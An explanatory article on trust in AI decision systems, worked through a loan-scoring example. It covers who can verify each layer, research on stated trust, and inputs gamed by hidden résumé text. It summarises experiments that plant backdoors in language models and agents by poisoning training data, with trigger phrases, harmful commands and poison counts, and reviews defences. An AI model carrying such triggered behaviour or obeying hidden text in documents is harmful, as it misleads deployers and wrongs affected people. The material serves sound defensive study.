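# Trust in AI decision systems: inputs, models and interfaces

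## What does a person rely on when an AI system makes a decision?

An AI decision system is software that makes or supports a decision about a person by comparing that person's data with patterns in past cases. Banks use these systems to decide on loans, employers use them to rank job applicants, and hospitals use them to recommend treatments. The organisation that uses the system is its deployer, whether or not it built the software. The person the decision is about, called the affected person, usually never sees the system. The deployer may not see much of it either, because it often buys the data from one company and the model from another.

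In *Fiduciary Responsibility*, a position paper on public trust in automated decisions, Harper and Weber (2022) divide AI decision systems into three layers: collecting and preparing the data, building the model, and what people do to interpret, communicate and act on its predictions. The decision pipeline is the whole chain, from collected data to the result that a person sees and acts on. Harper and Weber distinguish systems in which the public can see the last layer from those in which the public sees none of the three and only the deployer's staff see the last.

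### One loan application

Suppose a woman asks a lender for a loan. This example is far simpler than a real system but has all the parts. The lender takes her application form and buys a report on her from a credit bureau, a company that collects and sells records of people's debts and payments. From these documents, the lender gets four numbers: she earns $42,000 a year, existing debts take 30% of that, she last missed a payment 36 months ago, and she has lived at her address for 3 years. These numbers are the input at the time of decision.

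The model is the rule that turns the input into a prediction. This one adds up points. Every applicant starts with 500, gains 2 for each $1,000 of income, loses 2 for each percentage point of income that goes on debt, gains 1 for each month since the last missed payment and gains 4 for each year at the same address. The numbers 500, 2, 2, 1 and 4 are the model's parameters. A training program set them, rather than a person at the lender. It used the records of many past loans, called the training data, which included whether each borrower repaid. It adjusted the parameters until the scores separated good loans from bad ones as well as it could. The developers kept some other past loans out of the training, as test data, to measure how often the finished model was right about loans that weren't used to build it.

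Her score is therefore

500 + (2 × 42) − (2 × 30) + (1 × 36) + (4 × 3) = 572.

A score only predicts repayment, so the lender needs a threshold to turn it into a recommendation. This lender has set the threshold at 580, and the recommendation is to approve at or above that score and refuse below it. The threshold is a business choice. With a lower one, the lender would make more loans and lose more money on some of them. An employee sees "572, refuse" on a screen and follows the recommendation, despite being able to overrule it.

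The applicant then gets a letter with reasons. The screen and the letter together are the interface, the part of the pipeline that people see. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, publishes an official interpretation of the rules for such letters. Its *Comment for 1002.9* says that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough as a reason. One accepted way of choosing the reasons is to compare her points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or just above the threshold. Suppose those applicants averaged 80 points for income, −62 for debt, 52 for time since a missed payment and 16 for residence, and she got 84, −60, 36 and 12. She falls 16 points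 short on missed payments and 4 short on residence, so the lender names those two factors in the letter.

Anyone can redo this sum by hand. A large neural network works in the same order, from input through parameters to output, but it may have billions of parameters, too many for anyone to follow the arithmetic by reading it.

The lender might also hand the application to a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The input then includes the lender's written instructions and whatever documents the software retrieves, such as the current credit policy or her bank statements. The output is prose, perhaps a paragraph recommending refusal with a reference to the policy, and there may be no score or visible threshold anywhere. People now rely on a few more things: that the instructions were the ones the lender meant to give, that the software fetched the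 right document in the right version, and that the paragraph has something to do with how the recommendation came about. A reference to a source doesn't settle this. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, a proposal for records that connect a model's claims to their evidence, point out that a citation can be irrelevant, incomplete, out of date or unrelated to the sentence it follows. (Both work for the organisation that develops the system they evaluate, so their distinctions are more useful here than their results.)

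### Who can check which step

Each step of the loan decision rests on an assumption, and the four parties to the decision differ greatly in how well they can test it. The fourth is the auditor, someone other than the system's operators who checks whether the system behaves as the operators claim or the law requires.

| Layer and assumption | Employee | Applicant | Deployer (the lender) | Auditor |
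|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: the past loans are correctly recorded, untampered and similar to today's | Cannot check | Cannot check | Can check its own loans; depends on the seller for a bought model | Can examine samples if the owner of the data allows it |
| Input: the records are true and are hers | Can compare the form with supporting documents | Knows the facts best; can dispute entries at the bureau | Can compare sources with each other | Can trace sample records to their origin |
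| Model: the version the lender named and tested is the one that ran | Sees a product name at most | Cannot check | Can check if it runs the model itself | Can rerun old applications, given the model and the logs |
| Score and threshold: the lender applied the approved cut-off | Can compare the two if both are on the screen | May learn a credit score, under US law; cannot see how the lender applied the cut-off | Sets the cut-off and can check every case | Can recompute decisions from the logs |
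| Screen: it displays the model's real output | Has only the screen | Never sees it | Can compare the display with the logs | Can do the same, given both |
| Letter: the reasons are the ones that determined the decision | Can compare the letter with the screen | Can compare the letter with her own life, but not with the model | Can recompute the reasons | Can recompute the reasons for a sample |

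The applicant knows one row better than anyone else but can check almost nothing in the others. The lender could check most of them, though it needs the seller's cooperation for components it bought. The parties also want to know different things. According to Ozturk and Aydiner, a deployer wants to know whether it can defend a decision afterwards, and an auditor wants to know whether it can reconstruct what the system did without privileged access from the vendor. An individual, who has no audit department, wants to examine the basis of an answer herself and get the same result on a second look.

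The entries in the table are also best cases, because a right to check does little to help if the check is not thorough. In its *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax, one of the large US credit bureaus, the CFPB, a US regulator, found that Equifax handled about 765,000 disputes a month and in the vast majority accepted, without any review, the answer of the company that had supplied the disputed record. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

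### Trust, trustworthiness and verification

To trust something is to rely on it. Ashoori and Weisz (2019) note in *In AI We Trust?*, a survey experiment on AI in decision-making, that researchers disagree about whether trust is an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. They treat it as an attitude, following an older definition by Lee and See: the expectation that an agent will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable. A questionnaire can measure this attitude, but it may not show whether someone relies on a system. A loan applicant may think a lender's model is bad and still depend on it, because every lender she could go to uses something similar.

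Something is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on, and it can deserve this for one purpose but not another. Harper and Weber cite a definition by Jacovi and colleagues on which a model is trustworthy with respect to a "contract", roughly a stated promise about its behaviour, if it can fulfil that contract. A lender's model might rank applicants very well by their risk of default and still treat some group of them unfairly, so it would be trustworthy for ranking risk but not for treating applicants fairly. Harper and Weber's own framework, which they take from sociology, explains public trust by whether people perceive an institution as competent, honest and concerned for their welfare. Because those perceptions can be wrong, the framework explains trust but can't establish whether the institution deserves it.

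People verify something so that they don't have to rely on it. Someone who recomputes the score of 572 from the four inputs no longer has to trust the lender's arithmetic, but still has to trust the inputs. Most verification moves reliance elsewhere in this way, ideally to a place where mistakes are rarer or easier to spot. Logs have the same limit. Ozturk and Aydiner observe that a record can be complete, signed and independently verifiable while the answer it describes is wrong.

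### How a fault gets through a layer that works perfectly

If the refused applicant actually last missed a payment 48 months ago, but the bureau's software counted the months only up to a fixed date a year in the past, then the refusal was based on a wrong number. With the right number, she would have scored 584 and got the loan.

Every step after the bureau worked correctly. The model added the points correctly, the lender applied its threshold, the screen displayed the model's actual output, and the employee followed the policy. The letter was also correct, since "time since last missed payment" was the factor that lost her the most points. If an auditor tested the model on the lender's test data, it would perform as well as before. Each layer works from the previous layer's output, so testing one layer alone can show only that it did its own job. The model cannot detect that 36 should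 have been 48, because 36 is an ordinary value.

According to the CFPB's order, on 17 March 2022 Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. Until 8 April, the software used a fixed date instead of the current one to work out some facts about consumers, such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. Equifax then applied scoring models to the wrong facts, including those of FICO, whose scores American lenders use widely. The CFPB does not fault the FICO formulas; they produced wrong scores because their inputs were wrong. By Equifax's count, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and 139,000 saw a drop of 25 points or more. The CFPB thought that thousands may have had worse credit terms as a result. *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, the CFPB's summary of the case, traces the error to "test code"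 that Equifax had put into a live system. The company paid a $15 million penalty for this and its other violations.

The CFPB describes the mistake as one in the calculation, not in the stored records, so a consumer who had checked her own file in those three weeks would probably have found nothing to dispute. A lender that bought the score would have seen a plausible three-digit number, and examining any single score more closely would not have revealed the error. An analysis that compares people's scores with and without the faulty code shows the scale of the error.

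Faults can also start at the last stage, when people are told the result, even if every earlier stage worked. The CFPB found that between February 2022 and May 2023, Equifax sent about 250,000 people letters saying it was still investigating their disputes when it had already finished, so they had no way to know there was a result.

The refused applicant will want someone to find the error and someone to answer for it. Finding it depends on inspectability, which is the degree to which outsiders can examine a system's data, model, records and behaviour well enough to test claims about it. If the pipeline is inspectable, an auditor can trace her 36 months back to the fixed date. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable party to explain a decision to someone entitled to judge it, and to bear the consequences. The lender refused her loan, but the bureau's software caused the refusal, so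 finding the error does not by itself settle what each of them owes her.

### What raises people's stated trust

Since most people can check so little about an AI system, researchers have asked what makes them say they trust one. Information about data and models fairly reliably increases the trust people report. Ashoori and Weisz had 320 crowdworkers rate short scenarios in which AI helped decide a prison sentence or a meal plan. On a four-point scale, the average trustworthiness rating rose from 2.0 to 2.4 when the scenario described how the developers had trained and tested the model, and from 2.1 to 2.4 when people could examine the model's reasoning. Information about the model's confidence had no clear effect on the rating.

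Participants read in one sentence of the scenario that details about the training data and the model's accuracy would be made available, but the scenario included none of those details. The promise of information was enough to change the rating, even though participants had not yet seen whether the data were any good.

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) used simulated loan approvals, which are closer to the running example. Average trust was 2.98 when participants got no explanation, 3.51 with a basic one and 4.22 with one they could interact with. Novices responded most to whether there was an explanation at all, while experts' trust more closely matched the quality of the system. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) summarises earlier work in which trust also depended on the accuracy the developers stated, the accuracy people saw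 for themselves over several predictions, and the confidence score beside each prediction. The accuracy people see for themselves is the most useful of these because it reflects how the system performs, but loan officers see little of it because they never find out whether the people they turned away would have repaid.

The reasons a language model gives for its answer also make people more willing to accept it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gave high-school graduates exam problems too hard for them to solve, each with a model's answer. Half the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 57% of them, while those who also saw an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 66%. The paper concludes that such explanations persuade without informing. But the accuracy rates it reports imply that acceptance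 rose from about 61% to 75% for correct answers and from about 53% to 58% for wrong ones, so most of the extra acceptance went to correct answers. With only 25 people in each group, both readings are uncertain. The paper also cites an experiment by Sharma and colleagues that bears more directly on stated trust. People who saw answers one at a time rated those with unfaithful explanations, which misreport what determined the answer, as just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

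Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) present the clearest case against taking stated trust as evidence in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. They built a deliberately indefensible model to predict whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass, ignoring grades and all other information. They showed its predictions for eight candidates to 83 people in three groups. The first group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a line about who had made the model. The second also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of that plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. The added information was true but didn't help anyone judge whether the model was fair.

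Average trust was about 50% higher in the group with the most information (25.3) than in the group with the least (16.8). The best-informed group also followed the model on 83% of candidates, compared with about 70% in the other two groups. Twelve of the 28 people who saw the least information noticed some problem with race or gender, and fewer did in each of the better-informed groups. No participant worked out what the model was doing. The sample is small, the model is unrealistic, and the groups did not differ significantly on several questions about bias and ethics. But all three groups judged the same model, which deserved the same trust from each, so the higher ratings don't reflect a more trustworthy model. That inference doesn't need a large sample or a realistic model.

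One of the true facts, an accuracy of 93.7%, is less impressive than it sounds, because 94.8% of the candidates in the data passed. A program that predicted a pass for everyone would have been right more often. A lender's employee who reads "94% accurate" on the screen likewise needs to know what share of past borrowers repaid.

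## How can poisoned training data change what a model decides?

A training program sets a model's parameters to fit past records, so anyone who can add, change or delete those records has some influence over every later decision. In data poisoning, an attacker alters or adds training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker could be someone at the lender, a debt collector that reports which loans went bad, or a company that sells loan records. For a language model, it could be anyone who publishes a web page.

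### Three false records

A rule even simpler than the lender's points model could use only income, in thousands of dollars, and be based on six past borrowers. Those who repaid earned 40, 50 and 60, an average of 50. Those who defaulted earned 10, 20 and 30, an average of 20. The rule puts each new applicant in the group with the nearer average, so the boundary is 35, halfway between 20 and 50, and the lender approves anyone above it.

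Now someone adds three false records of borrowers who earned 50 and defaulted. The defaulters' average becomes

(10 + 20 + 30 + 50 + 50 + 50) ÷ 6 = 35,

and the boundary moves to halfway between 35 and 50, which is 42.5. The lender now refuses an applicant who earns 40, although every real borrower with that income or more repaid. It would also refuse the woman in the running example, who earns 42. Nobody touched her application or the lender's software.

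An attacker could get part of this effect by deleting a real borrower's record. Removing the borrower who earned 40 and repaid raises the average of the repaid group to 55 and the boundary to 37.5, and leaves no false record for an inspector to find. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) notes that almost all published attacks insert or replace text, and calls deletion understudied.

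With this rule, true records dilute false ones. If the lender had 300 real defaulters with an average income of 20, the same three false records would raise that average only to about 20.3 and the boundary to about 35.15. Experiments on language models show that large datasets don't give this protection against all poisoning.

### What the attacker wants, and what a test can see

Some attackers want the model to make as many mistakes as possible. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) calls this indiscriminate poisoning. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants to change the result for one or a few cases and little else. The paper gives the example of a loan applicant who corrupts the training data so that the lender's model approves his loan. An attacker can also target a whole group. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes poisoning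 meant to make a simple classifier treat groups unfairly, and reports that relatively few false records had a strong effect.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Suppose the lender's form has a reference field that applicants almost always leave empty, and someone adds false records of repaid loans to the training data, all with the same code in that field. Training would give the code a large number of points and hardly change the other parameters. Anyone who knew the code could then get a loan by writing it on the form.

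Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on the test data if the test data are clean. Targeted poisoning may barely change it. Suppose the lender tests the income rule on 1,000 borrowers, of whom 20 earned between 35 and 42.5, and 15 of those 20 repaid. The original boundary gets 15 right and the poisoned one gets 5, so accuracy falls by one percentage point. The lender could easily put that down to chance, but the poisoned model would deny loans to 15 people who would have repaid. A backdoor may not lower accuracy at all, because none of the test applications contains the code.

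Researchers therefore report a second number, the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the result the attacker wanted. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for instance, reports both numbers for backdoor attacks. A lender can't calculate the attack success rate for a model it has bought, because it would need to know the trigger.

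### How many labels decide one loan?

Gupta and colleagues tried to measure how easily targeted poisoning could change individual decisions. One of their datasets has 11,200 loan records for training and 2,800 for testing. They assumed an attacker who can change only the labels, which here mark past borrowers as good or bad. For each test applicant, they looked for the fewest labels the attacker would have to switch so that a linear classifier, the same kind of rule as the lender's points model, could match all the labels and also give that applicant the result the attacker wants.

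They proved that finding the exact number belongs to a class of problems with no known fast solution, so they calculated limits instead. On the loan data, the lower limit averaged 111 labels and the upper limit averaged 3,548, or between 1% and 32% of the records. In a census dataset, the upper limit averaged only about 3% of the records, and in a set of handwritten digits, switching two labels was enough to make a classifier read a particular 0 as a 4.

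The loan figures probably overstate how many records an attacker would have to poison, so they are less reassuring than they look. The method counts every record that the final rule gets wrong, including borrowers whom a linear rule would have misjudged without any attack. Repayment is hard to predict, so a large share of the 3,548 may be ordinary errors.

Gupta and colleagues also suggest that a refused applicant could use the calculation to find a small set of past records on which her refusal may have depended, and contest the decision if any of those records is wrong. She would need access to the training data, which applicants don't have.

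### The 250-document experiment

Developers usually train a language model in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Earlier research on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to get 260 million poisoned tokens into the data, which is a lot.

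Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data matters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier work had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model size and data. In each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They ran each of the resulting 24 set-ups three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in total.

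The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. To test it, the researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is given the ones before it, so random strings score very high. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase that went with visibly degraded text.

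With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and with 500 as well, and by the end of training the increase in perplexity was above 200. The largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this made no clear difference. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training text is easy to work out:

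250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens

13 billion parameters × 20 tokens = 260 billion training tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. That share is about 22 times larger, but the attack worked equally well.

Clean text does not dilute the poison as true records did in the income example. This is probably partly because a rare trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so nothing there counteracts the poisoned documents, whereas each real defaulter pulls the average back towards 20. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the extra clean data.

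They found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They taught this to a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters by continuing its training on data that included poisoned text. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5% of the data, but the success rate still depended mainly on how many of them the model had seen.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor's success. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant the switch to German in GPT-3.5 Turbo. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.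 In the formulas they fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely increases as the dataset gets larger.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In pretraining, the switch to German faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data. In fine-tuning, when all the poison came at the start, 100,000 later clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Training that directly opposed the planted behaviour worked much faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training almost removed the backdoor from the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The researchers knew which behaviour to train against, but a lender with a poisoned model would not.

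The pretraining experiments produced gibberish or a change of language, not biased decisions. To wrongly refuse loans to people from one town, a model would have to recognise the town and still write a sensible-looking assessment. The study doesn't show how many poisoned documents that would take. The researchers also say that they didn't demonstrate a complete attack, because they didn't show that a backdoor could survive the training a developer would realistically do afterwards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

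### Replications and a dispute

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested backdoors in agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running commands on a computer. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, using different amounts of clean and poisoned data. As in the earlier work, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but more were needed. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and 750 were not always enough, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

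In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining text of three models, turned the models into agents through several stages of clean training, and then tested whether the agents would run a harmful command when they met the trigger. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and an ordinary phrase as the trigger, the backdoor worked on 92.7% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model, 51.9% in the 1.7-billion one and 13.1% in the 0.6-billion one. They counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, which favors the attacker. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, so the tests did not reveal the backdoor.

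The amounts of poison in these experiments differ enormously.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 100 | Failed |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 250 | Worked at every size |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answers in German | 50 to 90 | Success rate above 80% |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | Hidden action by an agent | About 1,000 | Commonly worked |
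| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, rare trigger | Harmful command | 2,500 | Worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single run |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, rare trigger | Harmful command | About 500,000 | Worked on 10.5% of prompts, averaged over three runs |

The figure of 250 poisoned documents is for making a model produce gibberish, and more complicated behaviour seems to need more. The finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data has held up better, at least in fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues can't confirm it for pretraining, because they used the same amount of text throughout, so the number and the share rose together.

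The studies also conflict on whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive later training. Hu and colleagues found that theirs did, and they describe the earlier backdoors as having survived too. Souly and colleagues report the opposite in their own appendix. The results may be compatible, since Hu and colleagues used far more poison in their main experiments and did not later train against the planted behaviour. For a deployer, this means that clean fine-tuning might remove a backdoor but is not evidence that the backdoor is gone.

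For lending, the ordinary trigger matters more than the harmful command. Hu and colleagues' trigger was a company's name in a file's location, which a user would type without thinking of an attack. If a lender's model had a backdoor triggered by an employer or street name, applicants would set it off themselves by filling in the form truthfully. None of these experiments tested such a backdoor in a loan model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) comes closer than most because it tests whether pretraining text can plant a preference for one of two competing entities, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

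General damage follows a different rule from backdoors. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predict clean text as the poisoned share of their training text rises. Their results roughly fit

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the poisoned share, Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and C and a are fitted numbers that change with the size of the model and the length of training. In a simple theory where the model responds smoothly to small amounts of poison, a would be 2, and halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and most of the paper is an attempt to explain why. Here, clean data do dilute the poison, as they did in the income example. An attacker who wants to ruin a large model in general needs much more material than one who wants to plant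 a single odd behaviour.

### False facts and the decisions built on them

Poisoned training data can change a model's decisions without a trigger. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and matching models on the true versions. They used each model in a guessing game with eight city cards. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picked the card that best fitted the answers. The pick could therefore change only if the answers did.

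After training on 1,000 false statements per fact, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct questions. In the game, the false capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the truthfully trained models. Correct picks fell by more, between 3.3 and 26.4 points, because a mixture of true and false answers can lead the rule to a third city. The results from direct questions therefore greatly overstated how often the planted falsehood itself decided the outcome, and did not reveal the other mistakes.

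A correct answer to a direct question also did not show that the model's picks were unaffected. With 500 false statements per fact, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 picks that changed from the true capital to the false one. Similarly, an auditor might ask a lender's language model whether people in some occupation tend to default and get a sensible answer, but still not know whether the model's recommendations about those people were sound.

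A medical example is closer to real decisions. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack by planting false medical information in The Pile, a large public dataset for training language models. They poisoned the text on some medical concepts and left others alone for comparison. Even a small amount of misinformation made the models give more harmful answers. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, which discusses how hospitals should manage such systems, notes their finding that the corrupted models could still do well on common medical benchmarks. A hospital that chose between models by benchmark score could pick a poisoned one.

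### What has happened outside laboratories

All the attacks described so far are experiments, and none of these studies documents a lender or hospital that made wrong decisions because of poisoned training data. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, explains how attackers might switch the labels that record whether past borrowers defaulted, so that a credit model approves risky loans or refuses good customers. It presents this as a threat, not something that has happened. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because a model with a successful backdoor would look normal.

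There is better evidence that the conditions for an attack exist. Developers train language models on web text that strangers can edit. According to an estimate by Carlini and colleagues, cited by Souly and colleagues, an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining dataset.

Models might also learn from falsehoods already in circulation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales, when police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu deliberately trained a model on real posts of this kind. Arson arrests then appeared as fact in 15 of its 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. They also mention that Amazon opened an inquiry in 2020 after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic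 answers. The fault in that case was the choice of online sources, not the training. For medical systems that look up documents, tampering with those documents is often a more pressing concern than poisoned training data, as argued above in the discussion of hospital practice.

### Defences and what gets past them

Provenance records show where each piece of training data came from and who has changed it since. They can expose a file that someone altered after collection, and they let a developer exclude a source that turns out to be bad. They can't show that a record was true when it arrived. If a debt collector with a valid account reports three false defaults, the provenance records will correctly trace all three to that account. A lender that buys a finished model also faces the risk that the seller tampered with the training procedure. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning,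 and no record of the data would reveal it.

Filtering removes suspicious material before training, but when a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, the filter has to catch nearly all of them. If an attacker plants 10,000 documents, a filter that removes 97% of them still lets 300 through, which is more than the 250 that were enough in the gibberish attack. Poison can also be hard to recognise. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were ordinary prose, with no strange format to search for. In what Fendley and colleagues call clean-label attacks, a human reviewer would agree with the label on every altered example.

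Outlier detection looks for records that differ from the rest. It might flag the three false defaulters in the income example, since no real defaulter earned more than 30. But people with good incomes do default, after an illness or a divorce, and a lender that deleted all their records would have a model that underestimates the risk of lending to high earners. The false records are also half of the defaulters, so a program that compares each record with others in its group may find nothing unusual about them. Souly and colleagues note that searches for improbable words in text also raise false alarms, because real text is full of oddities.

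Another approach is to limit the effect of any poisoned records that get into the training data. The developer divides the records into, say, 100 separate groups, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote of the models. As long as a fixed rule assigns each record to a group, one false record can affect only one model and so change only one vote. Suppose 80 models vote to approve an applicant and 20 to refuse her. Changing 29 votes would still leave a majority of 51 to 49, so 29 false records could not reverse the decision, whatever they contained. Levine and Feizi published a version of this method, called deep partition aggregation, in 2020.

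This guarantee is mathematical, which is rare, but it covers only as many false records as the voting margin allows. An applicant approved by 51 votes to 49 has no protection against even one. If a loan servicer has mislabelled accounts for years, the errors will be in all 100 groups and the models will give the same wrong answer. Each model also learns from only 1% of the data, so it will usually be less accurate than a model trained on all of it. That loss of accuracy may be acceptable for a points model but would probably be too great for a large language model, even though splitting the data would leave each model with only two or three of 250 poisoned documents.

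Developers can also test the finished model for backdoors. Some methods try to reconstruct likely triggers, and others look for internal patterns that distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. These tests work best when the attacker has been careless. *SilentCall* reports that when poisoned examples outnumber clean ones, the planted behaviour starts to appear without the trigger, so testers can catch it without knowing the trigger. A trigger that is an ordinary word is much harder to find, because testers would have to try thousands of words. They must also recognise the bad output, which is easy if the model produces gibberish but harder if it refuses a loan, because refusal is one of its two normal outputs.

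If poisoned data gets past all these defenses, the remaining option is to look for its effects. Alber and colleagues propose checking a medical model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. This can catch a false claim about a drug even if nobody finds the poisoned text, as long as the database covers that drug. A lender has no such database of who will repay, but it can compare its predictions with what borrowers later do. If poisoning gets bad loans approved, the losses should eventually show up. The comparison can't detect poisoning that gets good applicants refused, because those applicants have no repayments to compare.

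## Can the information used at the moment of decision be trusted?

A sound model can still make the wrong decision if its information about the case is wrong, for example if the credit bureau miscounts the months since the applicant's last missed payment. She scored only 8 points below the lender's threshold, and an error in any one of her other three numbers could also explain the gap: her income understated by $4,000, her debt share overstated by 4 percentage points, or her time at her address understated by 2 years.

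Bad information can enter a decision in at least four ways. A record may be mistaken, or the applicant may have arranged her data to get a better score. If the lender uses a language model, a document it reads may contain text written to influence its output. The model may also be following instructions that neither the applicant nor the employee can see.

### Mistaken records

The applicant can dispute a wrong entry at the credit bureau. This is a good remedy for an error she can see and recognise, but she often learns of it only after a refusal, and the lender doesn't have to reopen its decision when the file is corrected. As the Equifax case showed, the bureau may also fail to review a dispute properly, and an error in its calculations may not appear in the file at all.

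People also have little reason to dispute errors in their favour. If the bureau leaves out a missed payment, for example, the applicant gains points. A file that she has checked carefully may therefore still be wrong.

The lender can look for errors in both directions by comparing sources, such as the income on the form and the salary payments on a bank statement. If it can't check everyone, it should probably start with the scores near the threshold, because one ordinary mistake can reverse the decision on someone who scored 572 but is unlikely to do so for someone who scored 450.

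### Applicants who shape their data

Suppose the applicant lowers her debt payments from 30% of her income to 26%, which gives her the 8 points she needs. If she used savings to pay off a loan, she has less to repay each month and may well be a safer borrower. If she paid it off with money borrowed from her brother, who doesn't report the new loan to a credit bureau, her score rises by the same amount but her risk doesn't fall. The model can't distinguish the two cases. If many applicants replaced reported debt with unreported debt, a low debt share would predict repayment less well than it did in the training data.

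Hiring offers better evidence on this than lending, because applicants write the main document themselves. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés for text that software can extract but a human reader can't see, such as white letters on a white page. The résumés came from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company that employs one of the authors. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text contained only skills, job experience and similar content, with no command to the software. The practice is older than language-model screening. In the dataset that goes back further, the share of résumés flagged was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025.

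The true rate could be lower or higher than the 1% that Zhang and colleagues describe as a lower bound. They estimate that about 14% of the detector's flags were false alarms, which would lower the figure. They also checked 100 unflagged résumés and found no hidden text, but a sample of that size can't rule out hidden text in up to about 3% of unflagged résumés, which would be more than the detector found in total.

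Planted text works less well as more people use it. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on made-up résumés for an IT support job, applicants who planted text each gained less when several in the same pool did so, and that the advantage disappeared when most or all did. Until that point, applicants who planted nothing lose places, because a ranking can move someone up only by moving someone else down.

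### Why a language model can mistake a document for an instruction

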